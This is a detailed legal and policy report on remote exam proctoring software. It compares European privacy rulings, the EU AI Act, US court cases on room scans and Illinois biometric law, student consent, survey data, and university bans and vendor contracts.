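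In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the responsible minister cited the appeal judgment as showing that a university can set up proctoring in line with the GDPR. The judgment supports that point, but the judges were deciding on an emergency order while large exams on campus were still impossible, and they said the debate would be entirely different if online exams were no longer needed.

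That debate would also be different in 2026 because chatbots have made open questions with a plagiarism check a much poorer alternative. This strengthens the case for supervision, but not for supervising students at home if they can easily reach an exam hall.

### Why similar software got different results

The Amsterdam and Milan cases ended differently partly because the Dutch students needed evidence about software they couldn't inspect, whereas the Italian authority could examine Bocconi's own documents. Giannopoulou and colleagues also suspect that the Dutch result came more from the students' lack of evidence than from the merits of automated proctoring.

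The authorities also disagreed about the law. The Dutch district court accepted legislation that set out the main features of the public task, while the Italian authority wanted a specific law on profiling. Unlike the Dutch court, the Italian authority classed the analysis of students' faces and behaviour as biometric processing.

Ordinary video can also reveal someone's ethnicity or religion. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that this didn't make the recordings sensitive data, since the university wasn't trying to learn these things, and Eskens agrees. The students had demanded ordinary consent, but Eskens notes that sensitive data would have required explicit consent.

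This reading of the law may no longer be safe. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's spouse could disclose their sexual orientation and therefore counted as processing sensitive data. Giannopoulou and colleagues argue that automatically analysed exam videos should receive the same protection, because people and software may treat students differently based on what a video reveals. If courts accept that argument, a university will need a special exception even if it never looks for such information.

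In one of two decisions on exam proctoring, Denmark's privacy regulator ruled in 2018 against a high school that used automated proctoring. The school hadn't shown that the monitoring was necessary and proportionate, and it had no valid basis for sensitive data that the software might record by accident.

During the pandemic, the same authority approved a university's use of recorded proctoring. The university used it for only one exam, in which outside help would have been especially hard to detect because every student had to reach the same answer and didn't have to explain how. The university had chosen the least intrusive program, checked IDs by hand and at random, and kept the recordings for 21 days. The authority advised it to encourage students not to reveal sensitive information, which may work for items such as a letter on the desk but not for a student's skin colour.

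In guidance issued in May 2020, France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, said that live video supervision and occasional snapshots of video or sound did not seem disproportionate at first sight, but that facial recognition and remote control of a student's computer might be. On that view, a person watching over a video call would be easier to justify than much of the software described in earlier sections, although some live proctors also take control of the computer.

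The Portuguese authority objected most strongly to suspicion scores. It couldn't tell how the software calculated them, so it couldn't judge whether the data was necessary. It also doubted that human review was a real safeguard, because teachers had neither clear instructions nor an explanation of what had triggered a flag. Without these, teachers may have little choice but to trust the software.

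The Italian and Portuguese authorities wanted students to know how the algorithm reaches its results, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal feared that a full explanation would help students avoid detection. A compromise might be to name the kinds of behaviour that raise a score, such as moving out of the camera's view, without giving the exact thresholds.

Data transfers were another reason the Italian authority ruled against Bocconi while the Dutch court ruled for the University of Amsterdam. The Italian and Portuguese authorities both found inadequate safeguards for data sent outside the EU. In the Amsterdam case, the students didn't dispute that Proctorio encrypted the recordings and stored them within the EU, and the court found this protection sufficient.

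The decisions that reached a result on the merits compare as follows:

| Case | Software | Outcome and main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Danish high school | Automated monitoring | Unlawful: necessity not shown |
| Danish university | Recording | Lawful: one exam, 21-day storage |
| Icelandic university | Recording | Monitoring justified, but students and staff poorly informed |
| University of Amsterdam | Recording and flags | Lawful: no proven alternative during the pandemic |
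| Portuguese university | Recording and suspicion scores | Unlawful: opaque and disproportionate |
| Bocconi | Recording, flags and face template | Unlawful: no basis for biometric data, excessive storage, poor notice |

### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black bioinformatics student at VU Amsterdam, used equality law to raise a question that none of these decisions settled: whether proctoring software works equally well for everyone. The dispute was about face detection, not face recognition. During online exams in 2020/21, Proctorio displayed "face not found" or "room too dark", and Pocornie sometimes had to log in again mid-exam.

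Equality law made it easier for Pocornie to bring a case. Someone who can't inspect an algorithm may use general evidence to support a suspicion of discrimination, according to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Pocornie pointed to research showing that face detection tends to work less well on darker skin, and the university agreed that the software had caused some trouble. The institute decided in December 2022 that this was enough, so the university had to prove that the software hadn't discriminated.

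The institute found the university's first defence unconvincing. Proctorio cited an outside study that found no discrimination, but the study wasn't public. The university's own login data weren't enough to compare Pocornie adequately with other students. The institute gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

The university won on this point in October 2023. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) reports that the institute said Pocornie hadn't had more problems than other students. The institute attributed the problems to other causes, such as a poor internet connection or glasses, but added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

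Login data may not show the whole disadvantage. Pocornie took the exams with a lamp shining in her face, which she said her white classmates didn't have to do. If the lamp helped the software find her face, her login records could look normal because she had made up for the software's weakness. A controlled test with different skin tones and lighting would be better evidence than one student's login history.

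Critics also objected to the narrow focus on one student. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights tech november 2023* (2023) says that a professor at the university wrote the statistical report in its defence, and that the report didn't prove the software was free of discrimination. The digital rights group wanted the institute to examine the software in general, which would have been more useful to other students, but the institute still had to decide what had happened to Pocornie.

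Pocornie did win on how the university handled the complaint. The university took seven months, and the institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). The institute didn't blame the university for not testing the software beforehand, because the university had relied on Proctorio's information under pressure from the pandemic. A university that adopts such software now couldn't easily use that excuse.

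The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights can't issue binding decisions or impose fines, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), its response to the case, VU Amsterdam nevertheless apologised, promised to review its complaints procedure, and said it would reconsider whether it could hold remote exams responsibly.

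### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates proctoring software more directly than the GDPR does. Giannopoulou and colleagues note that the original proposal already classed AI that assesses students as high-risk. The final Act also lists AI for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests".

High-risk systems are legal under certain conditions. The vendor has to manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The institution has to assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority, and tell students that it uses the system. Public universities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. A student who is significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the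 system's role. This right will be hard to reconcile with the secrecy that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted.

The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people. A vendor could therefore struggle to claim the exemption by arguing that its flags only help a human reviewer. A lockdown browser that blocks programs on a fixed list may not count as AI.

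The Act's high-risk category for remote biometric identification doesn't cover software whose sole purpose is a one-to-one identity check, which confirms that someone is who they claim to be. A single comparison of a student's face with their ID card should therefore fall outside it. Repeated checks during the exam are less clear, because they look for impersonation, which is prohibited behaviour. The GDPR applies to the face data in either case.

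The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data in education, except for medical or safety reasons, which don't include preventing cheating. Software that estimates where a student is looking doesn't infer an emotion, so the ban shouldn't cover it. Software that labels a student nervous because of their facial expression would be illegal, even if a person reviewed the label. Vendors that analyse facial expressions therefore need to explain what their software infers from them.

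The Act's ban on emotion inference has applied since 2 February 2025. Its duties for high-risk uses such as exam monitoring were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The duties already apply unless that postponement became law, so a university should check the Act's current text before signing or renewing a contract.

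## Privacy law and court cases in the United States

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so a student's rights depend on the state and on whether the university is public or private. A student at a public university in Ohio won a ruling against a room scan, but the ruling no longer stands. In Illinois, students sued Respondus and several private universities over face data. Some of the universities had the cases against them dismissed because they lend money and therefore counted as financial institutions.

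### The room scan at Cleveland State

In January 2021, Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University, objected to a rule in a course syllabus that let proctors ask students to show their surroundings. The professor removed the rule three days later. But on 17 February, about two hours before an exam, the university's testing service emailed Ogletree that a proctor would check "your ID, your surroundings and your materials". Ogletree replied that confidential tax documents were out in the work area and there wasn't enough time to secure them.

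Most classes were remote because of the pandemic, and Ogletree said that health problems ruled out taking exams on campus. Three relatives were at home that day, so the bedroom was the only suitable place. Ogletree scanned the room when the proctor asked, which took less than a minute. The proctor saw no tax documents, but students in the exam could see each other's scans, and the vendor kept the recording.

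In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled for Ogletree, a student who had sued under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Judge J. Philip Calabrese decided the case in August 2022 and issued an amended opinion that December.

The university argued that a room scan isn't a search. Under the Fourth Amendment, a search occurs when the government violates a person's expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The university said that room scans were standard in the industry, that everyone uses cameras now, and that no other student had objected. It also cited Supreme Court cases in which police spotted marijuana plants from the air. Calabrese replied that anyone flying over could have seen those plants, whereas a camera can't see into a bedroom without the occupant's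 cooperation.

*Wyman v. James*, a 1971 Supreme Court case, gave the university a better argument. The Court held that a caseworker's visit to a welfare recipient's home wasn't a search, because the recipient could refuse and would lose only the benefit. A room scan is shorter than a home visit, nobody enters the house, and the student decides where to point the camera.

Calabrese thought *Wyman* applied only to a narrow set of cases, in which every recipient of a benefit has to accept the same limited visit. At Cleveland State, professors and proctors decided who had to do a scan, and the consequences of refusing were unclear. This distinction isn't entirely convincing, because a consistent policy would be fairer but would still let the proctor look into someone's bedroom.

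### Privacy against exam integrity

A search is unlawful only if it is unreasonable. Calabrese used a test for searches that serve a purpose other than ordinary law enforcement, which has four factors:

| Factor | What the judge found | Favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy interest | The home has the strongest protection, and Ogletree was an adult | Ogletree |
| Intrusion | Brief, but with short notice, few alternatives and inconsistent rules | Ogletree |
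| Government's purpose | Fair exams are a legitimate aim, as Ogletree accepted | University |
| Effectiveness | Little evidence that room scans prevent cheating | Ogletree |

The university relied on cases that allowed schools to test pupils for drugs without suspecting any particular pupil. Calabrese didn't think these cases helped the university much, because schools have custody of children who are required to attend, while Ogletree had chosen to enrol at a university.

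The university said that room scans deter cheating but offered little evidence. Because it let professors leave the scans out, it could not easily argue that exams depended on them. Calabrese pointed out that the university already used other safeguards, and that a final paper or project might remove the need for a scan. Evidence from elsewhere might not have helped the university, since the Twente reviewers complained about room scans.

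Calabrese prohibited the university from making Ogletree do another room scan unless it offered a reasonable alternative or Ogletree expressly consented. The order didn't protect other students, because the judge had no evidence that any of them had objected. Ogletree couldn't get damages, because the Eleventh Amendment protects state bodies from such claims in federal court.

### The appeal and the limits of the ruling

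Cleveland State appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states. Bloomberg Law's *Virtual Exam Case Primes Privacy Fight on College Room Scans* (2023) reports that lawyers expected the result to influence other students' cases and the way universities monitor exams. The appeal closed on 4 December 2023, according to the court docket on PacerMonitor.

Benne reports in *The Constitution and Online Exams* that a court later vacated the ruling in the student's favor for procedural reasons, which cancelled its legal effect. Whether room scans are constitutional therefore remains open. Other judges can still use Calabrese's reasoning, but they don't have to follow it.

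Benne also notes that the district court did not analyse whether Ogletree had consented. Ogletree had complained beforehand but did the scan when asked, which another judge might treat as consent. Benne argues that courts should consider teachers' power over students and require that the student knew they could refuse. That seems right, since it is hard for a student to raise a constitutional objection minutes before an exam.

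Even if the ruling had survived, it would have applied only to public institutions, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government. Above the Law's *Fourth Amendment Decision Isn't Going to Stop LSAT or Law Schools* (2022) notes that the privately run LSAT and private law schools could keep scanning rooms, while public law schools and bar exams could not use private status as an excuse. Pedrow and Cognato's *Federal District Court Finds Public University Cannot Require Student to Permit Virtual* (2022) says that private universities may still face privacy claims under common law, which judges develop through their decisions.

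### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 covers private organisations but not state agencies, which include most public universities.

*Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) describes the Act's main duties. An organisation that collects biometric data must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys it. It must get informed written consent before collecting the data, and protect the data with reasonable security. It can't sell the data, and it needs consent or a legal exception to disclose it.

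Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), people can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. For years, Illinois courts counted every collection of biometric data as a separate violation, so damages could be enormous. In 2024 the state legislature amended the law to limit each person to "at most, one recovery" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*).

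Suppose 5,000 students each take six exams, the software makes 20 face templates of each student per exam, and nobody obtains written consent. If each template counts as a negligent violation, the total is 5,000 × 6 × 20 × $1,000, or $600 million. If each student can recover only once, the total is $5 million. The old rule created especially large liability for software that checks faces repeatedly, even though the twentieth template of the same face adds little harm.

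On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the lower limit also applies to suits that were already pending when the legislature passed it, according to McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses by Holding BIPA Damages Amendment* (2026). The court reasoned that the amendment changed what people can recover but not organisations' duties. Vendors still need written consent, but the damages for failing to get it are now much lower.

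### When a university counts as a financial institution

BIPA exempts financial institutions that are subject to the privacy rules of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on how such institutions handle customers' data. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, said that it regarded colleges as financial institutions if they were "significantly engaged in lending funds to consumers". Many universities make or administer student loans, so private universities in Illinois used the exemption as a defence.

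In *Powell v. DePaul University*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois accepted this defence. Powell, a student, said that DePaul required Respondus Monitor for many exams without getting written consent to collect biometric data. DePaul produced its agreement to take part in the federal student aid programme. Powell accepted that DePaul lent money but argued that its business was education. Judge Robert Gettleman replied that lending could be significant without being the university's main activity, and dismissed the case on 4 November 2022.

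Two other private universities didn't get their cases dismissed so early. *Patterson v. Respondus, Inc.* (2022), from the same federal court, covered three class actions by people who had taken exams with Respondus software. One of the suits was also against Lewis University. In March 2022 the judge refused to dismiss the claims against Lewis under the exemption. In October the judge agreed that the exemption could cover a university, but found that the facts presented didn't show that Lewis was significantly engaged in lending.

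In *Harvey v. Resurrection University*, also from the Northern District of Illinois, a student said that Monitor's terms hadn't mentioned facial recognition before 21 January 2021. She had agreed to use the software but said she didn't know it would analyse her biometric data. In August 2022, Judge Mary Rowland accepted that the exemption could apply to universities, but left it for a later stage to decide whether Resurrection qualified.

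Harvey also argued that an exam isn't a financial transaction. Rowland rejected this because the exemption applies to the institution, whatever it is doing. On that reading, BIPA doesn't require a university that lends enough money to get written consent before collecting biometric data during an exam.

These are the results of the requests to dismiss that the judges in Powell's and Harvey's cases discuss:

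| University | Date of ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elmhurst (state court) | November 2021 | Dismissed |
| Northwestern | February 2022 | Dismissed |
| Bradley | March 2022 | Dismissed |
| Lewis | March and October 2022 | Case continued |
| Illinois Institute of Technology | July 2022 | Case continued |
| Resurrection | August 2022 | Case continued |
| DePaul | November 2022 | Dismissed |

The judges mostly agreed about the law but differed over how much proof they needed. Resurrection and DePaul had both shown the court their agreements with the federal student aid programme. But Powell had conceded that DePaul lent money, while Judge Rowland wanted to establish whether Resurrection regularly made or administered loans. Whether a student's case got past the first stage therefore depended partly on the judge.

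Such a suit can also be split between two courts, as Harvey's was. Rowland kept the claims about consent and disclosure but sent two others back to state court, because Harvey hadn't shown the personal injury that federal courts require. One concerned the missing retention policy. In the other, Harvey said that Resurrection profited from her data because it collected tuition fees and didn't have to pay proctors.

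### The Respondus settlement

The exemption protected universities because of their student loans, but Respondus had none and couldn't claim it on that basis. After more than two years of litigation, the company agreed to settle all BIPA claims against it and its private university customers in Illinois. Respondus' announcement, *BIPA Settlement*, doesn't state the amount.

Respondus denied breaking the law and said that Monitor had never stored biometric information "on its servers or elsewhere". It said it settled because students had sued nearly a dozen of its university customers, other customers feared being sued next, and its insurers wanted to limit their risk. It had also already spent over $1 million on legal costs, and the case hadn't reached the point where a court could examine its merits.

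The denial addresses only part of the complaint. BIPA requires written consent before an organisation collects biometric data, so collecting it without consent could break the law even if the software deleted each template immediately. Respondus's January 2026 student terms also allow a template to stay on a server for up to two days, which is hard to reconcile with a denial of storage, although the product may have changed since the settlement.

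Because Respondus settled, the students never got a ruling on whether Monitor collected biometric data in the legal sense. The settlement therefore doesn't establish whether similar software is lawful.

### Could the exemption cover vendors?

In 2026, two federal appeals courts extended the exemption to companies that check identities for financial firms. Lopez and Hasan describe the first case, *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services*. Customers who phoned the financial company John Hancock about their retirement accounts said that another company, Pindrop, had identified them by voice without consent. In May, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware and nearby states, upheld the dismissal of the claims against Pindrop.

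The court relied on a Federal Reserve regulation that lists activities closely related to banking. One is "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions". A company that does this can therefore be a financial institution even if it never handles money. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the claims against Amazon failed for separate reasons; the court in Delaware let one claim proceed but later granted Amazon summary judgment.

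The Seventh Circuit followed on 28 August 2026 in a case about voice checks for customers of the broker Charles Schwab. In *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026), published by Law.co, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that ruling for the customer would create a conflict with the Third Circuit over a question of Illinois law. He held that Nuance, which supplied the voice checks, was exempt to the extent that it authenticated Schwab's customers in financial transactions.

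A proctoring vendor could try to use these rulings. Such a vendor also authenticates people, its client may count as a financial institution because of student loans, and the regulation mentions nonfinancial transactions. The law firm Jenner & Block (2026), which represented Nuance, describes the ruling as covering vendors whose authentication work is closely tied to a financial institution's operations. Under a broad reading, matching a student's face to an ID card before an exam might qualify.

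But Easterbrook's wording is narrower than the regulation, and an exam isn't a financial transaction. Rowland could ignore that point for Resurrection because the university itself might be a financial institution, but it's harder to ignore for a vendor that claims the exemption through its identity checks. The argument is weaker still for software that analyses a student's face to flag suspicious behaviour, because that isn't authentication.

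An outside identity-check company may have a better claim to BIPA's exemption for financial institutions than the proctoring vendor that hires it. Stripe, which holds the ID picture and selfie for Proctorio's Instant ID, might count as a financial institution because its main business is payments. A student could then have rights under BIPA against one company involved in the check but not another.

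Courts may also want evidence before they exempt a vendor. According to DiCello Levitt, a law firm for the plaintiff, the Seventh Circuit in July 2026 revived a suit against Gunnar Optiks, an eyewear company whose software scanned customers' faces so they could try on glasses virtually. Gunnar had relied on a different exemption, for health care. Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption* explains that the court wouldn't apply it without some evidence. A proctoring vendor might have to show which transactions it authenticates and for whom.

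The Illinois Supreme Court has final authority over what Illinois statutes mean, so it could still reject the federal courts' reading. Until it rules, a vendor would be unwise to rely on two cases about telephone calls to financial companies and stop asking for written consent.

### Face templates that stay on the student's computer

Another Seventh Circuit decision from 2026 may help proctoring vendors more. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, phone owners complained that Samsung's preinstalled Gallery app made face templates from their photos and stored the templates on their phones. The court held that a company doesn't possess or collect biometric data merely by supplying software that creates it on the user's own device, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026).

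The outcome of a case could therefore depend on where proctoring software computes a template. Of the two accounts Respondus gave in 2026, only the one in which the template stays on the student's computer fits the Samsung ruling well. A vendor that wants to rely on the ruling should state clearly where its software computes templates.

A student could still argue that proctoring software differs from a phone's photo app, which sorts pictures for the phone's owner. Proctoring software reports its conclusions to the vendor and the university, and the student can't easily refuse to run it. The Samsung decision doesn't settle whether sending a flag based on a face template counts as collecting biometric data.

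The ruling gives vendors a legal reason to keep templates off their servers, where a breach could expose them. But students then lose the protection of BIPA's written consent requirement, which doesn't apply to software that collects nothing in the legal sense.

### Student records and California's statute

Outside Illinois, students often have to rely on the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal student-records law. It applies to institutions that receive federal education funding, which include most universities. Students can inspect their education records, and the institution generally needs consent to disclose them. An exam recording can be an education record, so FERPA may let a student see the video that led to a flag.

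FERPA does much less to limit proctoring itself. A university can share records with a contractor that does work its own staff would otherwise do, as long as it controls how the contractor uses the records. The law also doesn't restrict how much a university collects, so it wouldn't stop a room scan. Students can complain to the US Department of Education, but the Supreme Court held in 2002 that they can't sue to enforce FERPA's limits on disclosure.

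This weakness makes the Illinois exemption harder to defend. Some judges thought that exempting universities did little harm because federal financial-privacy law would still protect students. But under a regulation that Gettleman quotes in Powell's case, a university that complies with FERPA, the student-records law, is treated as complying with the financial-privacy rules. Separate federal data-security rules still apply. A DePaul student therefore loses the right to written consent, and the right to sue if the university doesn't obtain it, while federal financial-privacy law adds little to the protection FERPA already gave them.

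A 2022 California statute limits companies that proctor exams in education to the personal information they need to provide that service. How much this helps students depends on whether courts read "need" as loosely as the Ontario commissioner did. Even under a loose reading, reusing recordings to develop other products would be hard to justify.

### Complaints and questions to vendors

Students and privacy groups have also tried consumer-protection law. In 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, filed a complaint with the attorney general of the District of Columbia against five of the largest proctoring vendors. Bloomberg Law reports that the complaint accused them of collecting excessive personal data, including biometric identifiers. Because this approach targets the vendors' own business practices, it isn't limited to public universities, and it avoids the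 exemption for universities that lend money. But a complaint only asks the attorney general to act, and can't itself make a vendor change its software.

The US senators who questioned proctoring companies could not order changes by letter, but Proctorio and ExamSoft answered them publicly. If a vendor later uses students' data in a way that its answer ruled out, that answer could help a regulator show that the company misled its customers.

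## Student consent and university policy

Many universities ask students to agree to proctoring by accepting the vendor's terms or filling in a consent form. This agreement may mean little when a student has to pass the exam. Some universities have banned automated proctoring or offered another way to take the exam, while others have signed new contracts.

### Can students refuse?

Burgess and colleagues argue that law students can't meaningfully consent to exam software, partly because they can't find out what they are agreeing to. According to Exam4's privacy policy, the program accessed only data that the student created by taking the exam, but it also monitored and logged the student's activity. Both statements could be true if the log counts as data created by taking the exam, but the policy should have made that clear.

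Students aren't allowed to reverse-engineer the software to check what it does. Vendors have some reason for this ban, since a person who understands the software may be better able to defeat it. But the ban means students have to rely on what the vendor tells them unless someone independent has checked the software.

Even a clear notice wouldn't help someone who has no alternative. A law graduate who refuses the software can't take the bar exam, and so can't become a lawyer. Students at the pharmacy school covered by UCSF's *Remote Proctoring Examination Policy and Procedure* must complete their exams to progress on time, and the school adopted AI-driven proctoring for those exams during the pandemic.

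Privacy International's *Consent in Schools*, published in December 2026, says that people must be able to withdraw consent. It also argues that leaving education isn't a real alternative to accepting a technology. That argument is strongest for children, who usually have to attend school. University students chose to enrol, but they may learn about proctoring only after they have paid tuition and built their timetable around the course.

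The best reply is that institutions are entitled to set exam conditions. They don't ask students to consent to showing ID in an exam hall, and a degree would be worth less if each student could choose whether to be supervised. On this view, the conditions must be necessary and fair, but students don't have to agree to them.

This seems right about supervision in general, but it doesn't justify every method. The Ontario commissioner told McMaster that a university still has to show that the data it collects is necessary, even if students have ticked a box to consent.

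Some students agree to proctoring because they trust their university. In the 2020 survey by Balash and colleagues, 99 of 102 students had been required to use proctoring, usually by their instructor. A few said they weren't worried about the software because their university wouldn't choose anything dangerous. In a later survey, one instructor assumed that software recommended by the university was safe, and another relied on the technical staff to vet it. Hutchinson and colleagues cite research which found that universities often lack the expertise or oversight to vet software well.

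### What test-takers said in 2020 and 2024

Another reply to the consent argument is that many people like taking exams at home. One participant in Hutchinson and colleagues' survey would have needed an hour on the bus or a $30 ride to reach the nearest test centre.

Balash and colleagues recruited 27 students through Reddit and 75 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, in November and December 2020. Hutchinson and colleagues repeated the survey with 127 people from Prolific in August and September 2024, and published the results in 2026. Everyone lived in the United States and had taken a remotely proctored exam. These are the shares who agreed or strongly agreed:

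| Statement | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| I prefer online proctored exams to traditional ones | 30% | 53% |
| Online proctoring is too privacy-invasive | 52% | 34% |
| I'm concerned about sharing information with proctoring companies | 61% | 43% |
| I'm concerned about how much information they collect | 57% | 38% |
| Proctoring is a reasonable trade-off between privacy and exam integrity | 41% | 71% |
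| Proctoring is a good solution for monitoring remote exams | 50% | 77% |

Hutchinson and colleagues say in their introduction that acceptance of the trade-off rose from 41% to 77%, but their detailed results give 71% as the second figure. The 77% matches the result for a different question, whether proctoring is a good solution, where the 2020 figure was 50%. Acceptance of the trade-off therefore rose by 30 percentage points rather than 36, which is still a large increase.

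The paper makes a similar mistake about concern over installing the software. The text reports a slight rise, but the accompanying chart shows that the share who were at least somewhat concerned fell from about half to 39%. The chart is probably right because it fits the other answers.

It's harder to judge how far people changed their minds, because the two surveys sampled very different groups. In the first, 72% of participants were aged 18 to 24. Of the 134 people invited to the second, 12 (9%) were that young and 28 (21%) said they were students. A 40-year-old who takes one certification exam in a quiet study may feel differently about a webcam from a student who shares a flat and has proctored quizzes all term. Nearly half of the 2020 group had taken at least five proctored exams.

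Thirty of the 134 had also last taken a proctored exam in 2019 or earlier, so we can't learn much from their answers about how proctoring has felt since the pandemic.

Hutchinson and colleagues compared the students and non-students in their sample and found no significant difference in views on privacy. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample included only 28 students. If 71% of them accepted the trade-off, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 28), or about 17 percentage points either way.

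Students' acceptance of the trade-off has probably grown, though perhaps by much less than 30 points. If the different mix of people explained the whole rise, 41% of students would still accept the trade-off, and about 79% of non-students would have to accept it to bring the total to 71%. Hutchinson and colleagues would probably have noticed a gap that wide, even with so few students. The comparison doesn't rule out a separate effect of age.

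Students can also accept proctoring without consenting to it. In 2024, 86% of participants had still been required to use it for their most recent proctored exam. Hutchinson and colleagues suspect that some people have become resigned to losing their privacy, and such people may well report feeling comfortable. But resignation can't easily explain why 21 of the 29 participants who had taken proctored exams both during and after the pandemic said they wouldn't rather take the exams in person. Many gave convenience as the reason.

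Hutchinson and colleagues report that participants who knew more about the monitoring methods were less likely to prefer proctored exams. This would help the consent argument, but the odds ratio they give, 8.2, would normally mean that these participants were more likely to prefer proctored exams, so the result is hard to interpret.

Neither survey included anyone who had avoided proctoring altogether, for example by dropping the course. Those people presumably object the most.

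### Why the reviews are so much worse

Reviews of proctoring extensions in Google's store are much more negative than the results of the 2024 survey. The average rating is 1.5 stars, which would mean one satisfied reviewer in eight if everyone had given either one star or five.

Hutchinson and colleagues read 363 reviews in detail. Of these, 154 were entirely negative, 147 raised privacy or security concerns, and 112 described technical trouble. One reviewer said the software repeatedly failed to detect their face, ejected them from the exam and made them show their ID again, sometimes crashing the browser. Only six reviewers said they liked the extension. In the earlier study, Balash and colleagues classed 510 of 613 reviews as negative.

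People rarely go back to Google's store to praise software that worked, so its reviews are a bad guide to how often things go wrong. Hutchinson and colleagues found technical trouble in 31% of the reviews they read, but only 13% of their survey participants reported any. The survey is the better guide to typical opinion because participants were paid whether or not they had a complaint. The reviews show how bad an exam can be for a minority of students. Even if most of its students are satisfied, a university could still need an alternative for those whose faces the software can't find.

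### What instructors said

Instructors often choose the settings, but some, like their students, have little choice about using proctoring. For *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), Balash, Korkes and colleagues emailed all 3,460 people who had taught at George Washington University in 2020/21. Only 125 completed the survey, and 26 of those had used proctoring. Six of the 26 said their department required it, and two were giving standardised tests that came with it.

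Of the instructors who used proctoring, 11 agreed that it reduced cheating and 11 disagreed. Twelve thought it was a reasonable trade-off between privacy and integrity. Twenty-one turned on a lockdown browser, but only 13 recorded the webcam. One stopped using the camera halfway through because it often failed and students kept emailing to explain every movement they had made.

Another instructor saw an advantage in sending students through the proctoring system even when the monitoring was off, because the students would believe someone was watching. This may deter cheating without collecting much data. But a student who agrees to monitoring that isn't happening hasn't given informed consent, and will still feel the stress of being watched.

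Among the 99 respondents who hadn't used proctoring, 24 thought it was harmful to students, 11 worried about losing students' trust and 10 mentioned privacy. The response rate was too low for these numbers to represent the whole university, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

### Bans and restrictions since 2021

Several universities restricted automated proctoring while most teaching was still remote. York University's *COVID-19 Pandemic and Academic Continuity* (2021) records that a senate committee restricted online proctoring in February 2021. A month later, the senate at the University of British Columbia's Vancouver campus told faculties to stop using tools that combine automated recording with algorithmic analysis. According to UBC's *Message to the community regarding Senate vote on use of remote proctoring* (2021), the ban took effect at once, although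 the term was nearly over. UBC's Okanagan campus adopted a similar restriction, and the university's Proctorio guide for instructors still mentions both.

After spring 2021, the University of Oregon discontinued all proctoring tools that relied mainly on AI surveillance, citing students' privacy (University of Oregon, *AI proctoring tools discontinued after spring 2021*, 2021). The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign let its emergency contract with Proctorio lapse the same year. Inside Higher Ed reports that administrators gave accessibility as a major reason, along with privacy, data security and equity.

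These bans removed automated flags and suspicion scores, but not necessarily camera monitoring. UBC Arts ISIT's *Update on Proctorio & Alternate Exam Technologies* suggests using LockDown Browser with a Zoom call, so students still have to install software and a person may still watch them at home.

UBC also exempted courses whose outside accreditors require proctoring software. Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Proctoring Examination Policy* has a similar exception to its rule that students can ask for an alternative. The exception is understandable, since a university can't overrule an accreditor, but it applies to programmes in which refusing proctoring can keep a student out of their chosen career.

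Ending a central contract may not end proctoring on campus. The University of Colorado Boulder decided not to renew its Proctorio licence beyond August 2024. Only 5% of courses were using the software at the time, and 80% of the instructors who answered a survey said they didn't need online proctoring. Yet 21% of students had used it in autumn 2023, presumably because it was common in large courses. The business school, which accounted for 73% of the courses using Proctorio, continued proctoring under its own arrangement. About 2,000 students from across the university were taking the school's business minor.

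### New contracts in 2025 and 2026

In more recent decisions, universities have often replaced one vendor with another. Ohio State University announced in *Ohio State Selects Proctoring Tools to Support Teaching and Learning* (2024) that Honorlock would replace Proctorio that summer. Utah Tech University made the same change in summer 2026, when a five-year state contract ended.

Ohio University, a separate institution from Ohio State, moved to Proctorio in July 2026. According to Ohio University's *Updates to online proctoring* (2026), the change cut the price for students from about $6 an exam to $3. The university also expected better accessibility, although Illinois had dropped Proctorio over accessibility five years earlier. Proctorio may have improved since then, or the product it replaced at Ohio University may have been less accessible. Ohio University encourages instructors to reserve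 paid proctoring for high-stakes exams to limit costs and student anxiety.

Northern Illinois University renewed its Respondus licence from July 2026 without reducing the number of users or the features, after consulting faculty and negotiating lower costs.

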